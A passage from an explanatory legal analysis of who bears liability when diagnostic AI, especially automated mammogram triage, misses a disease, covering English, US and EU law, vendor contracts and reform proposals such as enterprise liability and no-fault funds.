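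In England, judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, so American jurors' attitudes have little direct bearing there. Judges may also assess a clinician's decision to override the AI by its outcome, but they have to give reasons, and the losing side can ask for permission to appeal.

The percentages can't establish a legal duty in any country. Even if 75% of people blame a radiologist for overriding a correct AI, that doesn't mean radiologists must follow AI. The participants didn't weigh that rule against the harm it would do to patients when the AI is wrong. The radiologist in the second version also made the patient no safer, since she missed the same bleed. A hospital could adopt double reading to impress juries without detecting any more disease.

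The experiments are more useful for understanding settlements. Penn State notes that most American malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record. Lawyers negotiate these settlements partly based on what they think a jury would do. If they expect jurors to punish radiologists for overriding the AI, a radiologist's insurer may pay to settle a claim over a decision that a court would have found reasonable.

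### Claims and decided cases

Very little litigation has tested any of this. In July 2026, the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court wrote in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that few cases on liability for AI harms of any kind, not just medical ones, had reached the courts. In September, NHS Resolution wrote that case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools.

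Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in England and Wales, may address the subject before the civil courts do. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner’s Court* (November 2026) says that coroners' decisions and reports raising concerns about AI "seem likely to start appearing". A coroner can't decide whether a doctor is liable, but an inquest can establish what the software did and whether anyone had reported problems with it. A family could then use that information in a negligence claim.

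Despite the lack of judgments, some claims may already involve disputes about AI. Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims* reports 15,236 new clinical claims in England in 2025/26, and NHS Resolution kept 84% of claims out of formal court proceedings. Many claims also concern treatment from years earlier, when far fewer hospitals used diagnostic AI.

These claims would be hard to count even with access to the files. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* is a freedom of information request for the number of claims since 2014/15 in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause. The agency listed it under the three causes in the title, none of which is specific to AI. If a radiologist wrongly followed an AI output, the agency might well record the claim as a missed diagnosis, and a search for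 equipment failures wouldn't find it.

Warnings about a wave of lawsuits are predictions. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* describes a report in which Medical Protection says clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system. Medical Protection wants the law changed, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but it has a point about who is likely to face the first claims. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation far more likely than claims against the developer.

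## The share of hospitals and manufacturers

Some patients have no clinician to sue. Suppose a screening service lets software clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist. The service then replaces one of its X-ray machines, and nobody notices that the software is less accurate on images from the new one. The software gives a woman with a visible tumour a cancer risk of 0.001, so the system clears her instead of deferring her case to a radiologist. Eighteen months later, a doctor finds the cancer, which has spread to her lymph nodes.

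Nobody had the job of reading the woman's images, so her lawyer cannot point to a radiologist's careless reading and has to look at decisions made before her appointment.

### The decisions behind an unread mammogram

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What might be careless | Would more care have helped this woman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold | The manufacturer offers settings and the hospital picks one | Raising the threshold to save time without estimating how many more cancers nobody would see | No, her score was below any threshold the service might have used |
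| Testing the software locally | The hospital, often with the manufacturer's help | Using the software with a new machine without a test | Probably, if the test had included enough cancers |
| Monitoring | The hospital sees its own results, and the manufacturer may see those of many hospitals | Ignoring a sudden rise in the share of women cleared | Only if the rise was apparent before her appointment |
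| Stopping the software | The head of the service, the manufacturer or a regulator | Leaving it on after reports of missed cancers | Only if the reports came before her appointment |

The last column matters because a careless decision gives the woman a claim only if it harmed her. If the hospital had raised its threshold from 0.004 to 0.008 just to save reading time, a woman with a score of 0.006 could have a claim. The woman in this case would not, because the software would have cleared her at either threshold.

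Well-calibrated software on a familiar machine also clears a few women with cancer. Of every 10,000 women it clears with a score of 0.001, for example, ten have cancer. The software works as designed in these cases, so it is probably not defective, and the service is careless only if it chose an unreasonable threshold.

An English court would presumably apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to that choice. It would ask whether responsible experts supported the threshold and had weighed the cancers nobody would see against the benefits. A service that used the saved time to read other mammograms more carefully, and found more cancers overall, would have a good defence. The ten women might then get no compensation. Human readers also miss cancers without being negligent, but in those cases someone has at least looked at the mammogram.

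### The hospital's own negligence

English courts can hold a hospital liable for badly organised care without blaming a particular doctor. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1993), the second of twins suffered brain damage after a long wait for a senior doctor to deliver him. The hospital was split between two sites and had no reliable system for getting a doctor to the delivery in time.

*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is closer to the screening example, because no clinician had made a decision about the patient. A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust responsible for the misleading information.

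Many American states recognise a similar doctrine of *corporate negligence*. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania listed a hospital's duties to maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee care and adopt adequate policies.

A hospital's duties for diagnostic AI begin when it chooses a product. It should check whether anyone has tested the product for the same use, on patients and equipment like its own. Evidence that software helps radiologists who read every mammogram doesn't show that the software can safely clear women without a radiologist.

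The hospital also needs enough specialists for the cases the software defers. If it knows they can't keep up, it can hardly blame them for the delay. Training should cover what the outputs mean, including that a deferral doesn't indicate that the patient is healthy, but it can't make up for a workload that leaves no time to look at the images.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that buys software that outperforms doctors in studies, then reduces its doctors' role to checking the software's suggestions. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. Most of the doctors would probably end up accepting whatever the software suggested. Each might be careless in a particular case, but the clinic created the conditions for that carelessness.

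A patient may easily prove that a hospital's monitoring was poor and still not receive compensation. Because cancer is rare among cleared examinations, a hospital that failed to audit them can argue that even a large audit would probably have found nothing. The patient has a better claim if the hospital ignored a warning that was clearer and easier to detect, such as a jump in clearances the week a new machine arrived.

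### Liability for staff and outside suppliers

A hospital is *vicariously liable* if it has to pay for an employee's negligence even though it did nothing wrong itself. Ueda and colleagues note that hospitals in Japan face this risk under the Civil Code when a doctor they employ uses AI and harms a patient.

The employee doesn't have to be a doctor. In the screening example, it could be the technician who connected the new machine and ignored an instruction to test the software first. But if the software failed and no employee did anything wrong, the doctrine doesn't help the woman. As Berz points out, AI systems aren't employees, and distant companies design and control them.

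English law sometimes also makes an organisation answer for its contractors. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson, the Supreme Court explained that schools and hospitals can owe vulnerable people a duty that they can't delegate. If a vendor ran the screening software on its own servers and its engineers carelessly released a faulty update, the woman might argue that the hospital had delegated part of her care to the vendor.

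However, in *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not responsible for the negligence of an independent laboratory that had prepared a tissue sample. That decision came before *Woodland*, and it is uncertain which case an AI reading service would resemble more. Either way, the woman would have to show that someone at the vendor had been careless.

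### What purchase contracts can change

A hospital and a vendor can agree by contract on who ultimately pays. Suppose a court awards the woman £600,000 and the hospital pays. If the contract caps the vendor's contribution at a year's licence fee of £80,000, the hospital bears the other £520,000, even if the software caused the whole injury. If the vendor has instead promised to *indemnify* the hospital for software errors, the vendor reimburses the full £600,000.

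Such clauses affect safety as well as cost. In an invented example, a £400,000 repair to the software would prevent three such injuries. With the cap, the repair would save the vendor only £240,000, so the vendor would have no financial reason to make it. The hospital would save £1.56 million, but it can't alter the software. It could offer to pay for the repair or threaten to change vendors, but only if it knew about the fault.

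The contract should therefore also give the hospital the information it needs to investigate a safety problem. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises manufacturers to secure the same information in their own contracts. It also advises them to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

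The woman may also have a claim against the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly includes software, whose status under the old rules was disputed. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive also covers cloud services, and providers of AI systems under the AI Act count as manufacturers.

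The existing test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the Directive adds the safety that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. If the product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. The woman could argue that cancer screening has this purpose, but the manufacturer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect software to find every cancer. A later version that finds more cancers would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

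The woman's best argument against the manufacturer is that it could foresee the software being used with the new X-ray machine, since hospitals regularly replace their equipment. If it neither tested the software on the new model nor warned hospitals to do so, the product may well be defective. But if the instructions clearly prohibited use with untested machines, she would do better to sue the hospital.

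A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the European Union requires courts to presume one or both in certain situations. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as the rules require | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
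| An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Disclosure is probably the most useful of these for the woman. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible. The court can then order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results for the new machine. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. An English court can choose whether to draw an adverse inference from a missing record, but under the Directive the product is presumed defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose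 evidence.

The other presumptions are less certain to help her. A missed cancer is hardly an "obvious" malfunction, because software that works properly also misses some cancers. Breaking the AI Act's oversight or logging rules could lead to a presumption of defect, but those rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The presumption for complex cases could help her show what earlier treatment would have achieved, but she would still have to show that the causal link was likely.

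A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. It can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a manufacturer that could have adapted its software to new X-ray machines might remain liable years after selling it.

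If a radiologist had carelessly approved the same wrong result, the manufacturer would still owe the patient full compensation for harm caused by a defect, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A contract can't limit its liability to the patient either. The manufacturer may, however, be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

A hospital can become a manufacturer by developing software for its own use or substantially modifying a product. Choosing one of the vendor's thresholds is unlikely to count as substantial modification, but retraining the model might, as might adding a deferral program that lets the software decide cases it was only meant to advise on. If nobody has put the software on the market, however, the rules apply only once someone first uses it "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear whether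 a public hospital's screening service qualifies as one.

### Which patients the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If software that a hospital installed in November 2026 misses a cancer in 2028, the old rules normally apply. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules.

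EU countries must also pass their own laws to implement the Directive, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October.

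Counts differ between law firms. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, although Lithuania's parliament had passed its law in June. On 4 December, Matheson found no published draft in Ireland, where the government had said it would meet the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that, as of the same day, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

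The delay matters to patients because an EU directive generally can't impose duties on a private company without a national law. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible, or sue the state over the delay.

The national laws also differ. Germany's lets courts order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. If a third party refuses, the court may impose penalties but doesn't presume a defect, although it would if the defendant refused. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding test for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

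Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, but Northern Ireland must implement the Directive. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A patient who sues a hospital for negligence doesn't benefit from the Directive's presumptions. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped with such claims. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

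In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it in October through its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The proposal might have made little difference when a clinician acted on the AI's advice. Berz notes that its drafters thought such cases raised no special difficulties compared with ordinary negligence, but she disagrees. The proposal would have been more useful to the woman whose mammogram nobody read. That patient can now get evidence from the manufacturer under one set of rules and from the hospital under another, although the manufacturer and hospital may blame each other.

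### American product liability and the learned intermediary

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A patient can usually base a claim on a manufacturing fault, a defective design or an inadequate warning. If she challenges the design, many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

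Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Suppose a vendor tells radiologists that its software is unreliable for women with breast implants. If a radiologist ignores the warning and a patient is harmed, the vendor can argue that it met its duty. The patient is left with a claim against the radiologist, unless she can show that the design itself was defective.

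The defence makes little sense if the software decides alone. When an autonomous system reads a patient's retinal photographs, the patient may meet only the assistant who operates the camera, so no doctor can interpret the warning. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses and should carry insurance, but this policy is not law.

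Federal law may also block a claim against a manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA premarket approval of a device bars many state-law claims. The FDA has cleared most AI devices through a lighter procedure based on similarity to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared that way.

### Whether clinicians absorb the blame

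Even if the law allows claims against hospitals and manufacturers, clinicians may still take most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who oversee automated systems can protect the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about medicine.

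The argument starts from the principle that blame should fall on whoever has control. Clinicians are blamed when an AI system fails, even though they don't control how it works. They therefore carry blame that belongs to the people who design, buy and manage the system.

It would be unfair to morally blame a doctor for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. But compensation often follows other rules. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for employees' mistakes that they couldn't have prevented, partly because employers can insure against them more easily than employees can. So showing that a clinician deserves no blame doesn't establish who should pay the patient.

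The claim about control is partly true. A radiologist can't change the model, but if she has the images, enough time and the authority to disagree, she controls the final decision. It is fair to blame her for approving a result without looking at the images. In the clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues describe, the doctors have much less control because the workload leaves them little time to think. If software clears a mammogram automatically, the radiologist on duty has no control over the result.

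Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, argue that liability should depend on how autonomous the software is. If AI only supports a decision, they say, the doctor who approves it bears the risk. But a hospital could then make software look less autonomous by requiring a doctor's signature. A doctor who has to approve 300 results in an hour has 12 seconds for each. She would bear the risk with little more control than if the software had decided alone.

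There is less evidence that clinicians do carry the blame. Few cases have reached the courts, and NHS employers normally pay damages for their staff. The mock jurors in the stroke experiments judged only the radiologist, so their answers don't show how they would have divided the blame.

Besides damages, a clinician may face an investigation by her regulator or lose patients' trust. American insurers must report payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national data bank, which hospitals check before they let her practise there. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that even if several parties share liability, the clinician may bear more than her share and partly shield manufacturers and hospitals. The EU rules on third-party fault limit this, but only if the patient sues the manufacturer.

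The best reply to the crumple-zone argument is that patients need one identifiable person who must justify the decision. If the hospital blames the vendor, and the vendor blames the hospital's settings, the patient may never get an explanation. A doctor who knows she will have to explain her decision also has a reason to review the case carefully.

This is a good reason to name someone, but it doesn't justify making that person pay or choosing a clinician who had no control. After an automatic clearance, the head of the screening service could explain who approved the threshold, how the service tested the software and what it did about warnings. The hospital or manufacturer could pay compensation. If a radiologist read the images, she should explain her decision, and the hospital should explain how much time it gave her.

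### Three ways to change the incentives

Parties can share liability for the same injury, and some already do. Reformers have also proposed *enterprise liability*, which makes the hospital liable for all negligence in its care, and *no-fault compensation*, in which a fund or insurer pays without proof of negligence.

| | Clinicians | Hospitals | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | A reason to be careful, but also to agree with the AI and to blame others | A reason to monitor the software, but also to shift blame to staff or the vendor | A reason to fix defects, unless a contract caps the cost |
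| Enterprise liability | Less fear of overriding the AI, and less financial pressure to be careful | The strongest reason to test, monitor and staff properly, but perhaps also to avoid useful AI | Depends on what hospitals can recover from them |
| No-fault compensation | Less reason to hide mistakes | Little reason to improve if every hospital pays the same contribution | Little reason to improve if the fund can't recover its costs |

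Ueda and colleagues point out that doctors, hospitals and vendors may become *jointly and severally* liable. The patient can then recover the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves. This protects her if one of them is bankrupt. But she still has to prove that at least one of them is liable, and the dispute over their shares can be expensive. Each party also has a reason to withhold information that could help the others.

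Under enterprise liability, the woman would not have to find out which employee made the mistake. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for a version of it in 1994. The NHS already works somewhat like this, because the employing organisation normally pays. But if patients must still prove negligence, a woman gets nothing when her missed cancer was among the errors the service had reasonably accepted. A stricter version could make the hospital pay whenever its software cleared a scan showing a cancer that a competent radiologist would have found.

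That rule would suit hospitals that let software decide alone, because they save reading time and choose the threshold. They could compare that saving with the compensation they expect to pay. But a small hospital might not be able to negotiate a good indemnity, and could reject software that would help its patients overall.

No-fault compensation already exists for medical injuries in some countries. New Zealand's public scheme covers treatment injuries and largely replaces lawsuits for damages. Sweden's patient insurance can pay for avoidable injuries, including those from wrong diagnoses and faulty medical equipment, without proof of negligence. Ueda and colleagues propose a fund or insurance for medical AI, modelled partly on ideas for self-driving cars. It would pay quickly and could then recover money from the responsible parties. They also want a body to investigate accidents and share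 its findings.

A fund for missed cancers would need a rule about which cancers qualify. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, 82 of 53,043 women had interval cancers. If a fund paid each of them a hypothetical €100,000, the cost would be about €155 per woman screened. Many of those cancers would have been invisible at screening. If the fund paid only for visible ones, which made up 20–25% of interval cancers in earlier reviews, the cost would fall to €31–39 per woman screened, but experts would again have to decide what a competent reader should have seen.

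The incentives a no-fault scheme creates depend on who finances it. If all vendors contribute equally, those with unreliable software pay no more than the rest. The fund could charge more for products with higher error rates, but someone would have to measure those rates in comparable patients. Otherwise, the fund would penalise vendors whose products hospitals use for difficult cases.

For cases that no clinician reads, strict enterprise liability seems the better starting point. The patient would know whom to claim from, and the hospital that chose automatic clearance would have to pay for errors a radiologist would have avoided. If the software was defective, the hospital should be able to recover the cost from the manufacturer, and their contract should not cap the amount. Otherwise the manufacturer, which is able to repair the software, has too little reason to do so.
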